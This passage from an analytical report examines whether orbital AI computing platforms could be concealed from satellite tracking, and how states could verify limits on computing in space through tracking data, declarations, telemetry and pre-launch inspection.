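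Satcat, the public satellite catalogue, still lists the object as a piece of debris, *TJS-3 AKM* (number 43917). It may now be debris in the sense that it has been retired. In December 2025, the online satellite database *Spacecraft information* put it about 550 km above the geostationary ring, where operators often leave retired satellites.

The table compares how long each disguise lasted in public, counting from launch.

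| Satellite | Disguise | What exposed it | Who noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misty | Low visibility | Its brightness, then an orbit in old data | Amateurs | Weeks at most; after its second disappearance, about ten years |
| Prowler | No announcement, low visibility | Flashes, elimination and leaks | Cannon, then Molczan | Nearly 8 years to a sighting, 20 to an identification |
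| Cosmos 2491 | No announcement, debris label | A missing number and a UN filing | Hobbyists | Under 5 months |
| Cosmos 2499 | No announcement, debris label | Maneuvers | Hobbyists | Under a month; 5 months in the catalogue |
| TJS-3's companion | Kick-motor label | Maneuvers and steady brightness | AGI and other trackers | Probably weeks or months; nearly 8 years in the catalogue |

Prowler was in GEO, so it doesn't contradict a claim about LEO. The other cases suggest that a disguise fails fairly quickly once the object behaves in a way that doesn't fit its label. An object that never maneuvered could keep a false label much longer.

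### Known orbits and undisclosed purposes

An owner can also let everyone track a satellite but keep its purpose secret. The X-37B, an uncrewed American spaceplane about a quarter of the shuttle's length, has flown eight missions since 2010. The United States announces the launches but says little about what the craft does in orbit. In February 2024, about six weeks after the seventh mission launched, an amateur found the craft in an orbit that reached 38,838 km, far higher than on earlier flights. Brett (2026), in *X-37B Orbital Test Vehicle Fact Sheet*, finds little evidence for the recurring claims that it is a weapon, but outsiders still have to guess at much of its work. The same is true of China's spaceplane, which began its fourth mission in February 2026 (Zheng, 2026, *China sends fourth ‘Shenlong’ reusable spacecraft mission into orbit*).

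The X-37B can also hide smaller satellites. It released three on its fifth mission, between 2017 and 2019, and they did not appear in the public catalogue until the spaceplane had landed and all three had re-entered the atmosphere, according to Secure World Foundation's *X-37B Orbital Test Vehicle* (2024). The release dates are still secret. This is probably the best public counterexample to the claim about LEO, although the satellites were small and belonged to the country that ran the main tracking network.

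Russia has also hidden one satellite inside another. It launched Cosmos 2558 in 2022, and the satellite began following an American one, USA 326. In June 2025 Cosmos 2558 released a smaller craft that moved closer to USA 326, RFE/RL reported. Many people had tracked Cosmos 2558 for about three years without knowing that it carried the smaller craft.

A payload can operate while attached to its host satellite. In 2011 the US Air Force put an experimental missile-warning sensor on SES-2, a commercial communications satellite. The Air Force announced the sensor, but the satellite's orbit would have been the same if it had kept the sensor secret. A large communications satellite in GEO generates 15 to 20 kW, so a 1 kW computer would use 5 to 7 percent of its power. The small reference platform could fly this way without adding an object to the catalogue.

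A vague official description can draw attention to a satellite. China describes its TJS satellites as communications tests, but Orbital Focus reports signs that the first one carries missile-warning detectors. China in Space's *U.S. Spy Satellites Buzz Chinese Spacecraft* reports that two American inspection satellites approached three new Chinese satellites in April 2025, the same month the newest of the three launched. Even a close inspection can't reveal what software a satellite's processor is running.

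### Inside a declared constellation

A tracking anomaly occurs when a measurement doesn't match what was expected. A new Starlink satellite from an announced launch causes no anomaly if it appears in the right place and behaves like the satellites around it, whatever it carries. Agrawal told Clark that his unit puts its forces on alert for many Chinese and Russian launches but doesn't need to for cooperative launches like these.

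Adding a computer to a satellite would hardly change any of the tracking data. Suppose an operator put 20 kg of extra processors on an 800 kg satellite. The satellite's area-to-mass ratio would fall by about 2.4 percent, which is much less than the usual uncertainty in the density of the upper atmosphere. The satellite would hold its position with the same kinds of maneuvers, and its catalogue entry would still be correct.

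Small amounts of hidden computing also add up across a constellation. At 1 kW per satellite, matching the medium platform would take 100 satellites, less than 1 percent of Starlink's fleet of about 11,000. Matching the large platform would take 10,000, or most of the fleet. Hiding that much computing would be much easier on satellites that the owner has already declared as computers. A company with 1,000 satellites at AI1's average of 120 kW could conceal 12 MW, more than the large platform, by understating their computing power by a tenth, and it would not have to launch any unexplained objects.

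Comparing supposedly identical satellites may reveal one that differs from the rest. Slingshot Aerospace's Agatha software does this. SatNews (2024) reports that in July 2024 the software flagged one of three Chinese Yaogan-40 satellites launched together the previous September, mainly because of how its brightness changed over time. A few satellites with larger radiators than the rest could stand out in the same way. But a flag only identifies a satellite for analysts to examine, and the method won't find an outlier if the owner modifies the whole fleet.

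### The cases nobody knows about

The public learns that a satellite was hidden or disguised only when the concealment fails or the owner reveals it. The known cases therefore show what is possible but cannot show how often concealment works, because five exposed satellites could come from six attempts or from fifty.

Long disguises are especially likely to be missing from the known cases. If an owner hid a satellite in 2015 and the disguise lasts as long as Prowler's, the public won't learn of it until 2035. The known cases therefore make concealment look shorter-lived than it is. They also come from periods when satellites were watched to different degrees. Prowler went unseen when amateurs had barely begun to observe GEO, while a similar satellite today would have to avoid ISON and several commercial telescope networks.

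The record is also biased in the other direction, because militaries often keep their discoveries secret. A satellite hidden from the public may still be known to the government its owner wanted to avoid. The Soviet Union, for example, may have tracked Misty throughout, and it would have had good reason not to say so.

Counts of unidentified objects give a limited check on how many satellites are hidden. *Tracking and Identifying Anonymous ISON Satellites* describes an amateur's work to identify the anonymous objects in a Russian-run catalogue, which are mostly in high orbits. The amateur identified 107 of them, and five objects that observers can track regularly remained unexplained. This suggests that few bright objects in high orbits are unidentified. The count excludes objects too faint for the telescopes and satellites with a plausible but false description.

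### Which methods would work for a larger platform

Larger platforms are harder to hide. Misty was probably about the size of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose side covers roughly 55 square metres. The medium platform's solar array is six times as large and has to stay in sunlight. At Misty's altitude, the array would have a magnitude of about 0, based on the formula for a matt plate. Even if it were 60 times fainter, it would be visible to the naked eye under a dark sky. Its owner would also have to suppress its radar echo and the infrared glow from 100 kW of waste heat. No known stealth satellite has come close to this. Prowler is a more realistic precedent for the small platform in GEO, since satellites of its model generated only about 1 kW.

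A false label on the medium platform probably wouldn't last long either. The platform couldn't be mistaken for a fragment, so its owner would have to pass it off as a rocket stage. But it would have to keep its array pointed at the Sun, which would make its brightness steady, and steady brightness exposed TJS-3's companion. At 600 km it would need a reboost at least every few months. In GEO, sunlight would push it off course more than ten times as strongly as it would a typical empty stage, because the platform has so much area for its mass. The large platform would have the same problems, and its owner would also have to explain about seven launches.

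Hiding the medium platform inside another satellite fails because the platform needs too much power. The object carried inside Cosmos 2558 could stay dormant for three years on almost no power, but a working computer needs 100 kW. The host would need an array as large as the platform's own, which would make it conspicuous, and the owner would again have to lie about its purpose.

Describing satellites falsely, or declaring a fleet but understating its capacity, is the only method here that becomes easier with scale. One satellite with a 330-square-metre array and no obvious purpose would raise questions, but 83 more in a fleet of thousands would not. The large platform could be hidden this way if its owner already had a fleet of computing satellites. The project would need chip suppliers, engineers and operators who knew at least part of the truth, and leaks and paperwork have exposed hidden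 satellites before.

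## Who holds the data and whether it can prove compliance

If the US military found an undeclared 100 kW platform in low orbit and announced that it was Chinese, China could deny owning it, or admit owning it but say it was a communications satellite. Other governments would have to decide whom to believe, and most have no radar to check for themselves. The parties to an agreement limiting computing in orbit therefore need evidence they can show each other, as well as a sensor that can detect a violation.

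*Constant Vigilance?* (Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill, 2023), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, defines verification as collecting and assessing data to inform a judgement about whether a state is meeting its treaty obligations. The parties monitor one another, analyse the data and then decide whether someone has broken the rules. Space tracking can help with the monitoring. Governments weigh other things besides the data, so the decision is political as well as technical, as a 2024 United Nations working paper also stresses.

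Existing space law provides little basis for verifying compliance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no mechanism for checking that states comply, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space*. The treaty gives states a right to visit each other's installations only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and no state has ever used it. In May 2026, the centre and two other organisations brought experts together in Geneva to look for a way to verify the ban.

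### The main holders

*Verifying Compliance* (Silverstein, 2023), a study for the Secure World Foundation, concluded that no state had a comprehensive view of what was in orbit. The United States came closest, but its network had gaps in the southern hemisphere.

| Holder | Main sensors | What the public gets | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | Radars, telescopes and satellites | Most orbits, without margins of error | US forces, some allies and companies |
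| Russia | Military radars, ISON telescopes | Some orbits, mostly high ones | Russian forces, ISON partners |
| China | Missile-warning radars, telescopes, tracking ships | No catalogue comparable to the American one | Chinese state bodies, some regional partners |
| European Union | Radars, telescopes and lasers of member states | Limited data, no open catalogue | Member states, registered satellite operators |
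| Companies | Radars, telescopes, cameras in orbit | Selected findings | Customers, within the terms of their licences |

Russia's military tracking sites have mostly been in Asia since the Soviet Union broke up. The ISON telescopes extend its reach, with more than 50 in 17 countries according to UNIDIR's report, but the great majority of the sites are in the northern hemisphere, and the network concentrates on high orbits. Russia planned to nearly double its number of tracking telescopes. Silverstein thought it unclear how the war in Ukraine would affect Russia's equipment and foreign partnerships.

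China started later and has caught up quickly. It relies mainly on missile-warning radars and also sends tracking ships to the Pacific and Indian Oceans. It has access to telescopes as far away as Peru through the Asia-Pacific Space Cooperation Organization, which it leads. These accounts of Russia and China date from 2023, so they may understate both networks.

The EU's Space Surveillance and Tracking network (EUSST) has pooled national sensors since 2015 and had 15 member countries by 2023. The Netherlands Space Office reports that EUSST still can't monitor low orbit independently, because its radars cover too little of the world. EUSST warns registered operators about possible collisions, but it keeps its catalogue closed and doesn't pass on the maneuver plans operators send it.

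The United States and China could therefore each check much of what the other said about large satellites. A country without a network would have to rely on one of them, the EU or a company.

### Access in late 2026

The US Department of Commerce is taking over civil collision warnings from the military. Its Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) was still in pilot mode in late 2026. The Netherlands Space Office describes TraCSS's design as more open than EUSST's. Registered users get a database of satellites' characteristics, operators' contact details, and the orbits and planned maneuvers operators have submitted. Some of this is due to become public. A government could compare an operator's declaration with measurements of the satellite, but it would have to get those measurements elsewhere, because TraCSS starts from the US military's tracking data.

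Other recent arrangements have mostly added to the data the US government holds. American agencies hold a joint licence for LeoLabs' catalogue, which covers nearly everything the Space Force lists in low orbit. SpaceX gives the military its Stargaze observations and in return gets a more accurate catalogue than the public one. Six firms belong to the Space Force's commercial reserve, whose members agree in advance to support the military in a crisis. This commitment could leave the firms with less capacity for other customers when those customers most want to check an accusation.

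The Space Force's Joint Commercial Operations cell (JCO) buys observations from companies that together have about 150 sites around the world. It shares a picture of activity in orbit with allied and partner militaries. The picture is unclassified, but the Netherlands Space Office notes that only military users receive it.

GAO's *National Security Space* (2026), published in August, examines how the American military buys such data. JCO spent $76.8 million through an online marketplace between January 2023 and September 2025, in 590 purchases that averaged about $130,000. The total also includes images of the Earth and reports on radio interference. GAO found that the military generally buys a licence to use the data, and the company can still sell the same data to others. The price tends to rise with the number of people, organisations or countries that may see the data.

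At a meeting in June 2025, GAO watched JCO, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Department of Commerce arrange to share the cost of several months of telescope observations of the geostationary ring. The agencies bought rights that let any part of the US government use the data. Whether they could also publish the data or give it to a treaty partner would depend on the licence.

Even within the Space Force, some officials held back from using commercial data because of its cost, because they thought the licences forbade it or because they feared losing access later. A working group led by JCO could have answered many of their questions, but they didn't know it existed. GAO recommended that the Space Force publicize the group, and the Pentagon agreed. The marketplace contract expired on 31 July 2026, and officials told GAO they were working on a follow-on contract. Sharing data with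 a rival government would presumably be harder than sharing it within one service.

Companies can also withdraw access. In February 2026 an American firm sought to protect US military interests by temporarily stopping customers from ordering satellite images of the Middle East. A foreign government that relied on American firms to check American satellites would run a similar risk.

Commercial evidence can still be persuasive if the recipient can check it. In December 2024 a commercial report helped the US military identify possible secret airstrips in Ecuador. The United States passed the report to the Ecuadorian government, which investigated the sites and put the airstrips out of use. Reports of this kind are typically PDF files, so the recipient can look at the image but can't reanalyse it. Ecuador could check the report by sending people to the sites, but a government that received a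 similar report about a satellite would need access to another sensor.

### The case for tracking as verification

The Netherlands Space Office argues that tracking can verify some kinds of behaviour because a satellite follows a predictable path unless something disturbs it. Analysts can detect a departure from that path and investigate the cause. Its study assesses what tracking could show about each of a list of hostile or irresponsible acts.

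| Act | What tracking could show |
|---|---|
| Approaching or pushing another satellite | The positions and movements of both |
| Using a chemical spray or high-power radiation at close range | Only that the two satellites were close together |
| Destroying a satellite with a missile from the ground | The fragments, but not the launch or the impact |
| Scattering debris | The pieces, if they are large enough |
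| Jamming or hacking a satellite | Nothing |

The first and third acts change what is in orbit or where it is. Running a program on a satellite changes neither, so for tracking purposes it is most like hacking.

UNIDIR's report doesn't expect verification to catch every violation. It should detect significant ones in time and make cheating harder and more expensive. A simple calculation shows why partial detection can be enough. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch it. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating pays on average only when

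(1 - p)G > pL

or when p is less than G/(G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, any chance above 20 percent makes cheating a bad bet. This assumes that the other parties would impose the loss, which they may not do if they can't agree on what happened.

Azcárate Ortega and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as tracking, declarations, satellite images of ground facilities, inspections and public records. States had registered more than 85 percent of satellites and other spacecraft with the United Nations by 2023. But the registration convention requires states to describe a spacecraft's purpose only by its "general function", and "communications" would be enough.

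Daniel Porras suggested a fuller record in *Eyes on the Sky*, a 2019 UNIDIR paper. Each satellite would have a profile of its shape, mass, materials and mission, updated as sensors made new measurements. For a computing satellite, the profile could include the areas of the solar array and radiators, the declared power and the number of processors. Observers could check the areas from images and get an upper limit on the power, but they would have to take the number of processors on trust.

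Gleason (2024) also sees hope for verification, and through it for arms control in space at some point.

### What states keep back

The Netherlands Space Office expects open catalogues to stay permanently incomplete because states don't share observations of their own military satellites. The Space Force's restricted objects are one example. States also tend to withhold measurements made at the limits of their sensors' capabilities, since a rival could use them to work out what the sensors would miss. Those measurements could be the ones that matter for an undeclared small platform in GEO.

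Margins of error and sensor details often stay secret for the same reason, and without them outsiders can't tell how strong a claim is. Suppose a state says that a foreign satellite came within 500 m of its own. The accusation is well supported if the margin of error is 50 m, but if the margin is 1 km, the satellite might have been 1.5 km away. The Netherlands Space Office therefore wants states to share margins of error and sensor information as well as orbits, and warns that claims without them lack international credibility.

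Honest observers can also get different results. Silverstein notes that no global rule requires sensors to be calibrated in a standard way, and that organisations often keep their methods of analysis to themselves. Two organisations can therefore calculate very different collision risks for the same pair of satellites without anyone being able to explain the difference. The complaint extends beyond Western researchers, as a Russian delegate told a UN working group in 2022 that tracking systems don't collect data in a uniform and compatible way. Someone could also feed false data into the system.

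Better data would still not reveal motives, as Silverstein also stresses. This is less of a problem for an agreement on computing than for one on hostile behaviour, because a limit on capacity would apply whatever the owner's reasons. But a ban on particular uses, such as training models above a certain size, would still require evidence of what the computer did.

Silverstein's main condition is that each party should be able to verify compliance independently, because states usually make these agreements with rivals they don't trust. If one or two countries own all the capable sensors, the others can only accept or reject what they say. One alternative is an international body with its own sensors. The organisation preparing for the treaty banning nuclear tests runs a worldwide network, and its detectors of very low-frequency sound can pick up rocket launches. Silverstein doubts that states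 would build a collective network for space, because of the cost and pressure from their own industries. The Netherlands Space Office suggests an independent organisation with access to the existing national databases. This would cost less, but it would lack any data the owners had left out.

### When two checks are really one

Agreement between two sources is strong evidence only if they would not make the same mistake. If each source is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 0.25 percent of the time (0.05²). But if one percentage point of each source's 5 comes from something they share, such as a faulty formula, both will be wrong about 1.2 percent of the time, nearly five times as often, and in most of those cases they will agree.

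*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a failed check on a comparison of two satellite catalogues, CelesTrak's and McDowell's. Rovai counted the objects that one catalogue lists as still in orbit and the other as gone, using two programs to guard against mistakes. One was a Python program that read the catalogue files, and the other queried a database of more than two million linked statements built from the same files. Both found 932 disagreements, but the best later estimate is 220.

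The error came from Rovai's misunderstanding of the status codes, not from the catalogues. Both programs used the same list of codes. McDowell divides an object's history into phases, and the code gives the event that ended a phase. A spacecraft that docked with another therefore has a record ending in "docked", even if it later returned to Earth. Rovai's list treated every unrecognised code as "still in orbit". Gemini 8, an American crewed mission from 1966, counted as a disagreement because McDowell's record ended when it docked and CelesTrak's recorded its landing. Of the 932 supposed disagreements, 640 involved codes of this kind.

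Rovai then read McDowell's definitions, corrected the list and got 261 disagreements. This was still wrong because the correction counted any object that had exploded or collided as destroyed, although some are still in orbit as debris, including the Iridium and Cosmos satellites that collided in 2009. Adding a file of later events, which the programs had never read, removed 42 false disagreements and revealed one real one, for a total of 220.

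Rovai also tested whether AI models would write a better check. Three Claude models saw the faulty program and wrote 75 new ones, some after explicit requests for an independent method. Of these, 72 gave the same wrong answer, 932. Supplying McDowell's definitions hardly helped, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them also gave 932. The test covered only one task and one company's models, which could not look up further files. Even so, governments should be wary of treating a second analysis written by AI as confirmation.

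The 220 disagreements are about 0.3 percent of the roughly 69,400 objects that appear in both catalogues. The agreement on the other 99.7 percent is not between two independent sets of sensors, because CelesTrak redistributes the Space Force's list and McDowell, who does a great deal of separate research, also relies heavily on American tracking data. The military and SpaceX also exchange data, and the more they use each other's, the weaker the evidence that their orbits are accurate when they match.

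Two governments assessing a computing satellite could easily make the same error. Both might measure the medium platform's array correctly, using different cameras, but assume that it runs GB300 processors. If the operator had installed chips that did three times as much work per watt, both governments would underestimate the satellite's computing power by a factor of three. They could correct the error by inspecting the hardware or the purchase records, but not by using a third camera.

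Independent confirmation of the platform's existence and size is much more realistic. A second party would need to:

- observe the platform with a sensor that the first party doesn't control
- have the original measurements, with their times, calibration and margins of error
- work out the orbit and the size with its own methods
- check that both parties mean the same thing by terms such as "array area" and "in operation".

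China could do this for a large American satellite in low orbit, and the United States for a Chinese one. A smaller country could buy and compare images from HEO, an Australian company, and Vantor, an American one.

### From single events to continuing use

Most writing on verification in space concerns weapons tests and close approaches, where the parties can argue about a definite place and time. A test that destroys a satellite leaves fragments that other countries can track, sometimes for years. A close approach leaves less evidence. Cosmos 2612, for example, returned to nearly its original orbit after approaching ICEYE-X36, so observers needed data from the days of the encounter.

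Computing has no such moment. A platform might work within its limit for a year, exceed it for a month and then return to normal without moving or releasing anything. On the other hand, a continuing activity gives observers many chances. If each monthly check has a probability q of revealing a violation, the probability of finding it within n months is

1 - (1 - q)ⁿ

If each monthly check has a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation, the chance of detecting it at least once in two years is 92 percent. This calculation holds only if the checks measure something the violation changes and don't all fail for the same reason. If every check measures the orbit, none will detect a violation that consists of extra computing, however long observers watch.

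Evidence also has to arrive early enough to be useful. Silverstein argues that verification must expose cheating before the cheat gains a military advantage. Yearly checks might be enough for the medium platform, which would take about six years to reach the training threshold in the EU's AI Act, but not for the large one, which would take about three weeks. Buying data can take longer than that. In December 2024 the US military changed how it bought commercial data, and officials then expected reports on events on the ground to take four to six weeks to buy, however urgent they were. Pre-approved categories have since reduced the delay.

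The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, is a closer comparison than a ban on weapons tests in space. Its core took little more than a month to draft, but the two sides needed years to negotiate additional rules for checking compliance, because estimates of an explosion's size depended on assumptions about the rock and water at the test site. A limit on computing would raise a similar problem, because the amount of computing behind a given array depends on the chips. The parties would have to agree on how to estimate computing from the array or find a way to inspect the hardware inside.

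Inspecting satellites before launch is one way to verify what they carry. The Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate in 1988 to check that payloads contained no weapons, and Azcárate Ortega and colleagues discuss following a spacecraft from the factory to its orbit. For a computing satellite, inspectors could count the processors and record their model. If sensors then kept track of the satellite and no other spacecraft visited it, the parties could be fairly confident that it still carried the hardware the inspectors had seen. A visit would be a reason to ask for an explanation, although the parties would need an arrangement for satellites whose orbital data the United States restricts.

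Inspection would show a satellite's computing capacity but not how the operator uses it. As evidence of use, the operator could share telemetry, the readings that a satellite sends down about its condition. The United States and Russia exchanged telemetry from missile tests under the New START treaty. A steady reading of 95 kW from the medium platform's computers would show that they were busy, but not whether they were training a model or answering queries. The operator could also falsify the readings. Infrared measurements might expose a large discrepancy, but no network routinely makes them. If inspectors fitted a sealed meter before launch, its readings would be harder to falsify.

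Companies would object to outsiders examining their hardware, as chemical and nuclear firms have, and inspecting every satellite in a fleet of thousands would be very expensive. UNIDIR's report mentions quotas as a way to limit the burden. If one satellite in ten carried undeclared processors, inspecting 30 at random would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be 26 percent, and inspectors would have to examine about 300 to raise it to 95 percent.
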